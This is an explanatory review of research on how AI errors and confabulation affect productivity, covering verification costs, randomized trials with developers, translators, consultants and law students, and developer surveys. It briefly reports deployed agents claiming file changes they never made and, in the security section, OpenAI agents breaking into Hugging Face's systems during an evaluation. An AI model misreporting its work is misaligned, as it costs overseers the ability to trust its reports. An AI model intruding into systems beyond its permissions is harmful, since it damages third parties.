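Lijo tested verification directly, but with an AI reviewer instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs of nine figures each and could look up the figures in company filings. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model missed no errors. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. In the prompt's terms, the model saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost an average of 135 minutes later to missed errors.

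The model corrected the brief whenever it looked up a figure that exposed an error, so the only errors left were those it had not checked this way. The radiologists, by contrast, had the mammogram in front of them and still gave the wrong rating. The AI result comes from a single model that followed costs written into its prompt, so it shows that the theory can work in practice but is weak evidence of how people behave.

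### The cost of checking right answers

Because any answer might be wrong, users also check the right ones. In the 60-minute task, a model that abstained on every failure reduced the average from 75 minutes to 55, but the user still spent 20 of those minutes checking good answers. If the abstentions were reliable enough for the user to stop checking, the average would be *M* + (1 − *w*)*H* = 5 + 30 = 35 minutes. Counting the checks on both right and wrong answers, unreliability adds an average of 40 minutes, twice as much as checking the wrong answers alone. Some of the checking of right answers might be necessary anyway, for example to make sure a correct answer suits its purpose.

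Justifying that level of trust takes a lot of evidence. Lijo calculates that a user would have to check 352 drafts without finding a single error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. The drafts would all have to come from the same kind of task, and the user would have to start again with each new model version. An organisation that produces hundreds of similar documents could do this, but a mathematician or engineer whose hard problems are all different probably couldn't.

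Unnecessary checking can use up the time that AI saves. In another part of Lijo's experiment, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 20 briefs without errors, and the reviewer checked every figure. Haiku and the reviewer together took 3.2 times as long as Claude Sonnet 5.5 working alone, and Sonnet also made no errors.

### Warnings and expressed uncertainty

Answers that include the model's confidence could help users decide which ones to check. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues rewrote the explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. Readers' confidence changed with the wording. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers could better judge how often the model was right and which answers were wrong.

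This wording also reduces trust in some right answers. If a well-calibrated model marks answers as doubtful when it is 40% confident, 40% of those answers are right. The warning's value depends on what the user does next. If the user discards the answer and works by hand, the two-thirds threshold from the 60-minute task applies, and the warning saves time only if more than a third of the marked answers are wrong. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes appears on every answer, so it doesn't help the user decide which ones to trust.

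General warnings may not lead to more checking either. Lijo repeated the test with the false 3% error rate and added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer, again an AI model and not a person, described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

The best evidence on people's decisions comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three other language models, so they didn't depend on ChatGPT detecting its own errors.

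The doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the general accuracy figure and the individual ratings together, the trial can't show which of the two helped. The published summary doesn't separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong.

Three cases had right advice and three had wrong advice, so the overall improvement implies that any harm on the cases with right advice was smaller than the benefit on the others. This could change in ordinary use, where wrong answers may be much rarer. For example, scores might have risen by 17.2 points when the advice was wrong and fallen by 2 points when it was right, which would give the same average gain of 7.6 points. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, those effects would nearly cancel out.

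## Randomized trials of productivity across model versions

Unlike OpenAI's GDPval estimates, randomized trials measure how long people take to work with and without AI, so the results include the time users lose to wrong answers. Researchers can also test whether better models save more time by repeating a trial with newer tools or giving different people different models.

### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

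*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. The tasks were bug fixes, new features and other work that the developers wanted to do anyway. METR paid them $150 an hour.

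Each task went through three steps:

1. The developer described the task and forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, submitted it for review, made any corrections the reviewer wanted and reported the total time.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

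To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

where *T* is the time taken, *AI* is 1 for tasks with AI allowed and 0 for the others, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The last term, ε, is the variation that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The percentage change in time from allowing AI is then e^β − 1. It came to an increase of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

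Including the forecast corrects for differences in task difficulty. The coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. These were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for tasks in the other group. Comparing the average times without this correction would have given a slowdown of 34%.

Inaccurate time reports probably don't explain the slowdown. For tasks with screen recordings, it was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reports.

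Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI (%) |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20 |
| 34 economics experts | −39 |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38 |
| Measured result | +19 |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and AI caused no slowdown on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time. However, they misjudged AI's overall effect on how long their work took, even after finishing it.

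This mistake may have contributed to the slowdown, because developers who realised that AI was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues list excessive optimism among five likely causes. But some developers may have accepted slower work because it felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

### How much unreliable output contributed

Low reliability is another of the five likely causes. Developers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. After rejecting a suggestion, they sometimes tried a new prompt and sometimes gave up and undid the changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again by hand.

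All the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters of them read every line.

METR's staff watched recordings of 44 tasks on which developers were allowed to use AI, and about every ten seconds of footage they labeled what the developer was doing. Developers spent about 9% of the time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

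As a rough estimate from these shares, reviewing and cleaning up accounted for a little over half of the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, the nine percent of time spent on this work is about 11 of the 19 extra minutes. Without it, the task would still have taken about 108 minutes.

Developers spent some of those 11 minutes reviewing useful output. If they divided their reviewing time in proportion to the suggestions they accepted and rejected, they spent about 6 minutes on rejected suggestions, or a third of the slowdown. An assistant that withheld every suggestion the developer was going to reject would have saved that time. It might have saved more, because testing and debugging have separate labels, and developers must have spent some of that time on bad suggestions too.

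Developers also rejected many suggestions that weren't confabulations. They complained that the AI edited the wrong part of a file, broke the project's style rules or lacked information about why an odd-looking line had to stay. Code with these faults may work as described and still be unacceptable to the project. METR also had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests.

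Time spent reviewing confident false answers probably accounts for less than a third of the slowdown. The full contribution of these answers is unknown, because nobody classified the rejected suggestions by type of fault or measured how much debugging time the false answers caused. Broader unreliability could account for the entire slowdown, since a model whose suggestions were always usable would presumably have saved these developers time.

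The developers' familiarity with their projects also made AI less useful. It slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew well, while some reported that it saved them a lot of time on unfamiliar ones. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves a change to the project's history) estimated that AI had saved three hours.

Undetected errors are a smaller concern here than in most trials because the projects had strict reviewers. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes making corrections on tasks with AI and 9 minutes on tasks without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the effect of bad suggestions should therefore appear in the recorded time, although reviewers may have missed some errors.

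### The late-2025 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these estimates beside the first result:

| Group | Change in time with AI (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
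| Original developers, early 2025 | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18 | −38 to +9 |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4 | −15 to +9 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. But the estimates in the first two rows, if independent, differ by about 2.3 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, is therefore wrong to describe the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged.

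However, other things had changed besides the models. Six of the original developers didn't return, those who did had more practice with AI, and the tasks were different. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour.

METR calls the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because of selection effects. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Both kinds of selection remove cases where people expect AI to help most.

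Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would cut the time by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three. Across all ten tasks, the saving is 21.5%. If the developer submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

Unfinished tasks can bias the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the average time without AI is too low, and AI appears to save less time than it does.

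Timing work is less clear-cut when agents run in the background. Developers will understate the time saved if they count the whole period as time on the task, and overstate it if they forget to count short interruptions to check on the agent.

METR considers the estimates likely to be a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. That is convincing for time, since the main biases make the speedup look smaller, but the estimates are not necessarily a lower bound on the gain in the value of the work. Some developers chose different tasks because agents were good at them, and some said the quality of the result differed when they used AI, so a large gain in speed could come with a modest gain in value.

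The bias may have affected the estimate for new developers. Their projects included smaller and newer ones, where the first trial suggested AI should be more useful, yet their estimated saving was smaller than the returning developers'. The difference could also be due to chance, because the intervals overlap almost entirely.

METR's report on the follow-up gives no figures for rejected suggestions or time spent reviewing. So even if the developers became faster, the data don't show whether the newer tools made fewer confident errors, made errors that were easier to catch, or completed more of the work.

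### Translators using 13 models

A trial can avoid this problem by giving different models to different people at the same time. Merali (2024) did this in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* with 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each first translated a text without help, then translated five more with one of 13 models or, in the control group, without AI. The texts took about ten minutes each. Three experienced translators graded every translation out of 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned a bonus.

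Having any model cut the average time from 601 seconds to 414, a saving of 31%. To find out whether stronger models saved more, Merali related time to training compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model:

time = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + adjustments for the text and the language

The logarithm rises by 1 when compute rises tenfold, so *b* is the change in seconds for each tenfold increase in compute. Its value was −51 seconds, or 12.3% of the average time with AI, which is the saving reported in the paper's headline result.

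The estimated percentage depends on the form of the regression. Merali also ran the regression on the logarithm of time, which reduces the influence of a few very slow translations. The coefficient was −0.093, or a time saving of about 9%. Both versions support the conclusion that translators worked faster with models trained on more compute.

Each tenfold increase in compute also raised the average grade by 0.25 points, so the translators weren't saving time by handing in worse work.

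Merali divided the translators by how quickly they had finished the first text. Each tenfold increase in compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time. It saved the faster half 4.9%, which is too small to distinguish from no saving in a sample of this size.

Translation is also a favourable case for AI, because translators can compare the output with the original sentence by sentence. A mistranslation can read fluently, but a professional can usually find it without outside research. The results are therefore a weak guide to tasks where checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing one.

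### Consultants, data analysts and managers

A second experiment, reported in another paper with the main title *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), covered a wider range of work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or analysing test results. Each participant worked either without AI or with one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Experts graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 payment.

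Across all 13 models, participants with AI earned an average of 81% more per minute before bonuses, and their average grade was 3.9, compared with 3.3 for participants without AI.

To estimate the effect of newer models, Merali related the logarithm of time to the model's release date, in months since November 2022. The coefficient was −0.0069 per month. Over 12 months that gives e^(−0.083) − 1, or about 8% less time for each year later that a model was released (*p* ≈ 0.04).

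Part of this slope may come from access to AI rather than improvement between models, because the paper assigns month zero to participants without AI. If every model cut task time by 20%, participants at month zero would still be slower than those at later months, and the fitted line would slope downward even though newer models were no better than older ones. A regression using only participants with AI would avoid this problem.

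A separate regression on compute gave a coefficient of −0.0608, or about 6% less time for each tenfold increase. Compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, so it contributed 4.8% a year. Merali subtracted this from the total of 8.3% and attributed the remaining 3.5% to better algorithms. The abstract gives compute's share of the gain as 56%, but the paper's figures give 58% (4.8/8.3).

The data don't justify the precision of either number. The *p*-value for compute was about 0.31, which implies a 95% confidence interval from 16% less time to 6% more per tenfold increase in compute. Compute could therefore account for all of the improvement or none of it. Newer models also tend to have more compute and better algorithms, so the estimated effect of compute in a regression on compute alone includes some of the algorithms' effect.

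### Weaker gains on tasks that need tools

Merali distinguished analysis and writing tasks from "agentic" tasks, which required several steps with outside software, such as making a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it.

| Result | Analysis and writing | Tasks with outside tools |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings per minute with AI, including bonuses | $1.58 | $0.34 |
| Improvement in grade with AI (points) | 0.82 | 0.27 |
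| Time saved per year of model progress (%) | 10.7 | 4.8 |

None of the three results for the tasks with tools was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference in earnings between the two kinds of task was significant (*p* = 0.043), but the difference in grades was not.

Participants had a text chat with limited tools, so they had to operate the spreadsheet themselves and could use the model only for advice. The result therefore doesn't show that coding agents or other AI agents save little time. A model that could edit the file directly might have saved much more, though it could also have reported changes it never made, as some deployed agents do.

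### Better models without better finished work

For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also had the experts grade the quality of answers that the models produced alone. Those grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but grades for answers from people using the models didn't rise.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
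| People with weaker models | About 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with the strongest models | About 4.3 |

Merali concludes that people improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. A wish to save effort doesn't explain this well, because a participant who submitted one of the best drafts unchanged would have finished sooner and probably earned the bonus.

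Another possible explanation is that many participants never saw an answer that good. The models working alone received the whole task, whereas a person might ask about one part of it or leave out important details. The experiment wasn't designed to separate these explanations. The lack of a trend is also uncertain, because the comparison includes few models and a *p*-value of 0.85 means only that the data are compatible with no trend.

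If people replaced good passages with worse ones of their own, unreliability could do harm that the time model leaves out. In that model, a user who checks a right answer keeps it. But someone used to finding invented facts may rewrite correct work because it looks doubtful. To test this, a researcher would have to compare each language model's output with the participant's final version and identify which changes corrected errors.

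Merali uses the results to project that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The projection assumes that the 8% annual improvement continues and carries over to other work. It also doesn't account for later losses from errors that graders didn't notice.

### Law students and invented sources

Legal research is a harder test for confabulation, because a model can write a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) describes the first trial of AI assistance with legal analysis, in which some law students used GPT-4 for realistic assignments. The students worked much faster with it, but graders who didn't know who had used AI found only slight and inconsistent improvements in quality. Where quality improved, the least skilled students gained most. In a separate experiment with law school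 exams, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 improved answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions.

Schwarcz then worked with another group to test two newer tools: o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Vincent AI, a legal assistant from vLex that retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. Vincent ran on GPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*.

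The participants were 127 law students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota. Each did six assignments, including a client email, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint, according to Michigan's law school magazine, Law Quadrangle (2025). Each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, and the researchers randomized which assignments went with which tool.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports that o1-preview and Vincent both improved the quality of students' work and raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. The work done with o1-preview had more analytical depth. The work done with Vincent had no more hallucinations than work done without AI. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to the tools but didn't fund the research.

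vLex's *Ready for Primetime* quotes a passage from the study reporting that the assignments done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, a substantially higher number. vLex adds that Vincent hallucinated less than the human researchers. The published abstract supports only the weaker claim that Vincent avoided adding hallucinations, and vLex has an obvious interest in making the stronger claim.

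If every student completed both assignments with o1-preview, they produced 254 assignments, of which at most about 4% contained a hallucination. Suppose o1-preview saved 30 minutes per assignment, or 127 hours in total. The 11 hallucinations would cancel that saving if each took more than about 11.5 hours to correct. A supervising lawyer who looked up a false citation might fix it in minutes, but one that reached a court could take far more than 11.5 hours to resolve.

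The count also includes only hallucinations that stayed in the finished work. Students may have caught and removed others, and the recorded time includes any time they spent doing so. The count therefore doesn't measure how many hallucinations the tool produced or how long students spent looking for them.

The difference in hallucinations between Vincent and o1-preview fits the theory of missing facts. Case names and citations are largely arbitrary, so retrieving them should work better than reasoning about what they might be. But the two tools ran on different models and had different features, so the trial doesn't show that retrieval alone caused the difference. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the researchers think the tools help in separate ways and that combining them could bring larger gains, though the trial didn't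 test a combination.

Another trial, with about 100 second- and third-year students, appeared in April 2026. Schwarcz ran it with three other Minnesota law professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. Using AI in the early stages didn't reduce the students' later understanding of legal principles.

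The results were less favourable when students used AI to revise their work. According to a summary of an interview with Schwarcz in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, stronger writers sometimes did worse afterward, possibly because of fatigue, time pressure and excessive deference to the AI. As with the consultants, a capable person and a capable tool together produced worse work than one of them alone, but the law students seem to have trusted the AI too much, while the consultants may have trusted it too little.

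### Separating the effects of models, users and errors

Merali's experiments are the best evidence on model versions because participants were assigned models at random. They suggest that better models save people more time, but that the gain from one year to the next is modest. That may be partly because a better model reduces the work people have to redo, but not the time they spend checking, unless they decide to check less. Merali didn't record checking time separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

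Comparisons between trials are weaker evidence. Results in the legal trials improved from GPT-4 to the later tools, and METR's returning developers went from being slower with AI to apparently being faster, but in both cases the tasks and many of the participants were different. All of these trials appeared before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so their estimates may understate what the newest models can do.

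Productivity effects differ at least as much between users as between model versions. Slower translators and less skilled law students gained the most, while experts working on their own software projects lost time. The time model could explain this. Experts need less time to do the task by hand, so an answer must be more likely to be right to be worth checking. If checking takes 20 minutes, an answer needs a one in six chance of being right for a beginner who would take two hours to do the task, and a two in three chance for an expert who would take 30 minutes.

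Experts may also check more carefully than beginners, which would take them longer but leave fewer errors. In the translation experiment, there is some evidence against this explanation because average quality rose along with speed. However, the published results don't include separate quality figures for the slower and faster translators.

None of these trials isolates the effect of confident wrong answers on productivity. The trial with o1-preview and Vincent comes closest, since the researchers counted hallucinations and measured productivity on the same assignments, but the tools differed in too many other ways. In METR's first trial, researchers measured how much time developers spent reviewing model output, but didn't separate confident wrong answers from other faults. The experiments that gave doctors planted errors isolated the effect of wrong advice on diagnoses, but not on how long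 the doctors took.

A trial could combine the two designs. Every participant would use the same model on the same set of tasks with known answers. On a random half of the tasks where the model failed, the software would replace its wrong answer with a plain statement that it couldn't solve the problem. The difference in total time and remaining errors between the two halves would measure how confabulation affected those users' productivity. METR is considering using fixed tasks in future trials to address selection effects, and fixed tasks would also make this experiment possible with programmers.

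## Surveys and company records of productivity

Randomized trials take months to run, so their results often describe models that developers have already replaced. Surveys and company records are quicker to collect and can cover far more people. But they are more prone to selection effects, and most survey answers about productivity are guesses.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. They reported a median speed gain of 3x and median value gains of 1.4x to 2x.

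The value figure is a range because METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how long they would have needed to deliver work as valuable as last month's without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should also say they would have produced about half the value in one month, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably, which surprised METR.

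One question also covered other years, and the median respondent put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. Respondents gave all three figures at the same time, so the rise from 1.3x to 2x relies on their memory of the earlier tools. People who believe the tools have improved a lot will probably remember a smaller gain from the old ones. In METR's first trial, held around March 2025, AI slowed down developers who thought it had sped them up. Those developers were experts on their own projects, so a gain of 1.3x may still be right for other people.

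METR recruited survey participants from GitHub, academic directories, X, and its own staff and contacts. It paid about 70% of them, an average of $200 each. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, which could bias the results considerably. For example, if half of all workers had a value gain of 2x and the other half 1.2x, the true average would be 1.6x. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the second responded, the overall response rate would be 2%, but three quarters of the responses would come from the first group, and the survey average would be 1.8x.

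METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They know the evidence that people overestimate the effect of AI, so they may have corrected their answers toward the truth, or overcorrected. Another possible explanation is that they do different work. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, which would mean the other respondents' answers are probably too high.

METR's researchers also looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. In two cases they could see public results of the work, and they were confident that both people had overstated the gain. In two other cases, the claims didn't match what the researchers thought agents could do. A fifth person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but the researchers thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. They had too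 little information to judge the remaining two.

A few extreme answers hardly affect the median, so these cases don't show that it is wrong. The value questions also don't show how much productivity users lose to confident errors. A respondent who reports a 2x gain has presumably already allowed for time spent on bad answers, and might have gained more from a model that reported its failures.

### Estimates from coding transcripts

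In another study, METR replaced memory with records. It analysed 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code by seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. To estimate the time without AI, it used GPT-4o to shorten the transcripts and GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have taken to produce the successful output. In this estimate, failed, rejected and abandoned work counted as zero minutes, as did correcting trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

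The factors ranged from about 1.5x to 13x for different people. METR treats each one as a soft upper bound on that person's real productivity gain, for several reasons:

- People use Claude Code for work that they would otherwise skip. One staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight code contributions without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time.
- The transcripts leave out tasks that people did without AI, where there was no gain.
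- GPT-5 probably overestimated the time needed by hand. Its estimates were higher than people's in most of the 34 cases METR used to test it, and typically differed from them by a factor of two to three.
- Staff specialise, so they would have done their own tasks faster than a typical experienced engineer.

Several of the staff estimated their own speed gains for a few days, and every estimate was below the calculated gain. The usual finding is that people overestimate their gains, so this suggests that the calculated factors are much too high.

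The method can overstate the time saved when answers are false. Suppose someone spends 20 minutes on a task that would have taken an hour by hand, then another 20 minutes on a similar task that fails. If the user objects to the failed work, the factor is 60/40, or 1.5x. But GPT-5 tended to assume success when a user left a session without complaining. The factor is then 120/40, or 3x, as it is when nobody notices that the answer is false.

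Some of the time people spend checking is also missing from the record. If a person types a message at 9:00, reads the agent's code for 45 minutes and replies at 9:45, only two ten-minute windows contain a message, so the record shows 20 minutes. Leaving out the gap is right if the person was doing other work, but the transcript doesn't show whether they were. This matters most on hard tasks, where checking takes longest.

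The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel could explain much of the difference, since one person then gets work from several agents in the same time. METR cautions that the extra tasks may be less valuable. The person checking them may also give them less attention, although the study didn't measure this.

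METR took its ratio from Anthropic's work estimating time savings from conversations with Claude. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, adds an estimate of whether Claude succeeded at each task. Claude succeeds less often on more complex tasks, and accounting for failures lowers the estimated productivity gain.

The size of that correction depends heavily on the longest tasks. If one task takes an hour by hand and another takes ten, and trying Claude takes a tenth as long in each case, the user saves 9.9 hours when both attempts succeed. If Claude instead succeeds 90% of the time on the short task and 50% on the long one, and the user redoes every failure by hand, the average total saving falls to 4.8 hours. The long task accounts for 5 of the 5.1 hours lost. An estimate that ignores failure therefore overstates savings most on the tasks that seem to save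 the most time. Even an estimate that counts failures doesn't distinguish confabulation from honest admissions of failure.

### A security company's experience with new versions

Some users have reported that new versions hardly helped them. In early 2025, a founder of a start-up that uses language models to find security flaws in companies' code wrote that it had switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made fewer basic mistakes and described flaws better. The next two versions of Claude brought only small improvements on the company's private tests, and OpenAI's new reasoning models brought none, although scores on public benchmarks kept rising. Most of the other founders the writer had spoken to had similar stories.

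False alarms were part of the problem. Security engineers at large companies already have more alerts than they can handle, so the start-up told the models to report only flaws in live software, ideally software that attackers could reach over the internet. Even so, the models kept reporting code that looked risky but that nobody could exploit. They usually described such findings as potential problems, so these weren't strictly confabulations, but somebody still had to check them. The founder suspected that training had taught the models to sound clever in conversation, where pointing out a possible problem makes a better impression than confirming that the code is fine.

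The replies were mixed. A developer of the same kind of product had seen the same pattern but had limited false alarms by requiring the model to supply an input that triggered each flaw. A program then ran the input to check that it reached the relevant line of code. The owner of a business in another industry had spent heavily on an assistant for customers, but found it almost impossible to get the model to indicate when it lacked information and was thinking of closing the project. But a consultant wrote that within about six months the tools had gone from being worth an hour's training to being able to automate about half of the firm's work.

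Other replies suggested that reasoning models needed different prompts and supporting software, or that the start-up's tasks were still too long for any model. The second explanation could account for scores rising while results stayed flat. In OpenAI's GDPval estimates, trying GPT-5 saved time only if more than about 28% of its drafts were good enough. If a model's success rate on such a task rises from 5% to 15%, it succeeds three times as often, but the user still loses time overall by trying it.

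The account came from one company's private tests, which outsiders can't check, and it is a poor guide to what models can do now. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Models have clearly become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but these events don't show whether they raise fewer false alarms. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can ignore the failed attempts, while a security team has to look at every alert.

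### Time spent on corrections

Larger surveys suggest that many programmers encounter nearly right answers. In the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66% of respondents had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". This was the most common frustration, and 45% chose the statement that debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming.

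These are shares of people rather than of answers, so a developer who had one such problem all year counts the same as one who has them daily. The 66% also includes people who seldom use AI, since 24% of respondents ticked "I don't use AI tools regularly" and could tick other boxes too. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, the share among regular users could be from 56% to 86%. The survey also doesn't measure the rate of confabulation, because an almost-right solution may be an ordinary mistake or a misunderstanding of the request.

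Opinions of AI tools were worse for complex tasks. About 40% of respondents said their tools were bad or very poor at such tasks, and 30% said they were good or very good. Another 17% didn't use AI for complex tasks or didn't know. Among people who used agents, 69% agreed that the agents had increased their productivity, but only 38% agreed that they had improved the quality of their code.

In Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey, published on 6 October, 48% of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it (Stack Overflow, 2026). Only 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Developers also use AI mainly where they can catch errors more easily. According to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026), 67% use it to generate code in areas they know and 61% for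 debugging, compared with 20% for deploying, running or troubleshooting live systems.

Stack Overflow presents the share of respondents with some level of trust, 87%, as a huge increase from 31% a year earlier. That comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. In 2025, respondents could choose only degrees of trust or distrust. A developer who checks everything might have chosen "somewhat distrust" that year and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed their mind.

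Respondents to Stack Overflow's survey aren't a random sample of programmers. Our World in Data points out that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject. AI assistants now answer many of the simple questions that used to bring people to the site, and the company sells its archive of human answers as a way to make AI more reliable.

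Two companies that sell software to developers have surveyed them about rework. One of them, JetBrains, collected 28,945 responses for its 2026 report. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察：JetBrains 称 55% 受访者认为 AI 提高其创造力* (2026) reports that 76% of regular AI users said they now code faster. But 58% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spend more time correcting or rewriting it. At least 16% therefore spend more time reviewing without spending more time correcting. This fits the earlier point that users have to check right answers as well as wrong ones.

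Atlassian, which makes project management software, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in 2025, and 68% of the developers said AI saved them more than 10 hours a week. In the 2026 survey, the share saving at least 10 hours was only 26%, according to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*. That year, 65% of developers said they spend time correcting AI output that doesn't match what they wanted, and 49% spend at least four hours a week managing AI tools.

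The survey can't establish that rework consumed the savings. The 2026 sample was smaller, at 1,155 developers and 405 managers, and may have consisted of different people. Expectations could also have changed, because once everyone uses AI, people may forget how long the work used to take and report a smaller saving. Most of the developers (87%) still said that AI helps them deliver faster. Atlassian warns that the results are perceptions, not records of what happened.

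### Low-quality work passed to colleagues

A person can save time with AI by leaving others to check its output. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) explains that researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a coaching company, coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look polished but lack substance. The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025, according to BetterUp.

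In the survey, 40% of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month, according to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*. They estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work content they received, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. Most of it came from colleagues at the same level, but about 18% went from staff to their managers. Each incident took nearly two hours to deal with, and the researchers estimated the cost of this time at $186 a month per person.

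The Decoder adds that a large company could lose more than $9 million a year. That total fits a company of about 10,000 people if 40% of them each lose $186 a month. It wasn't taken from a company's accounts.

The estimates are also hard to reconcile. If a worker's time costs $50 an hour, $186 pays for less than four hours, or about two incidents a month at about two hours each. If those two incidents were 15.4% of the work the worker received, the total would be only about 13 pieces a month. Most office workers receive far more emails and documents than that. Either most workslop takes much less than two hours to deal with, or people overestimated how much of it they get.

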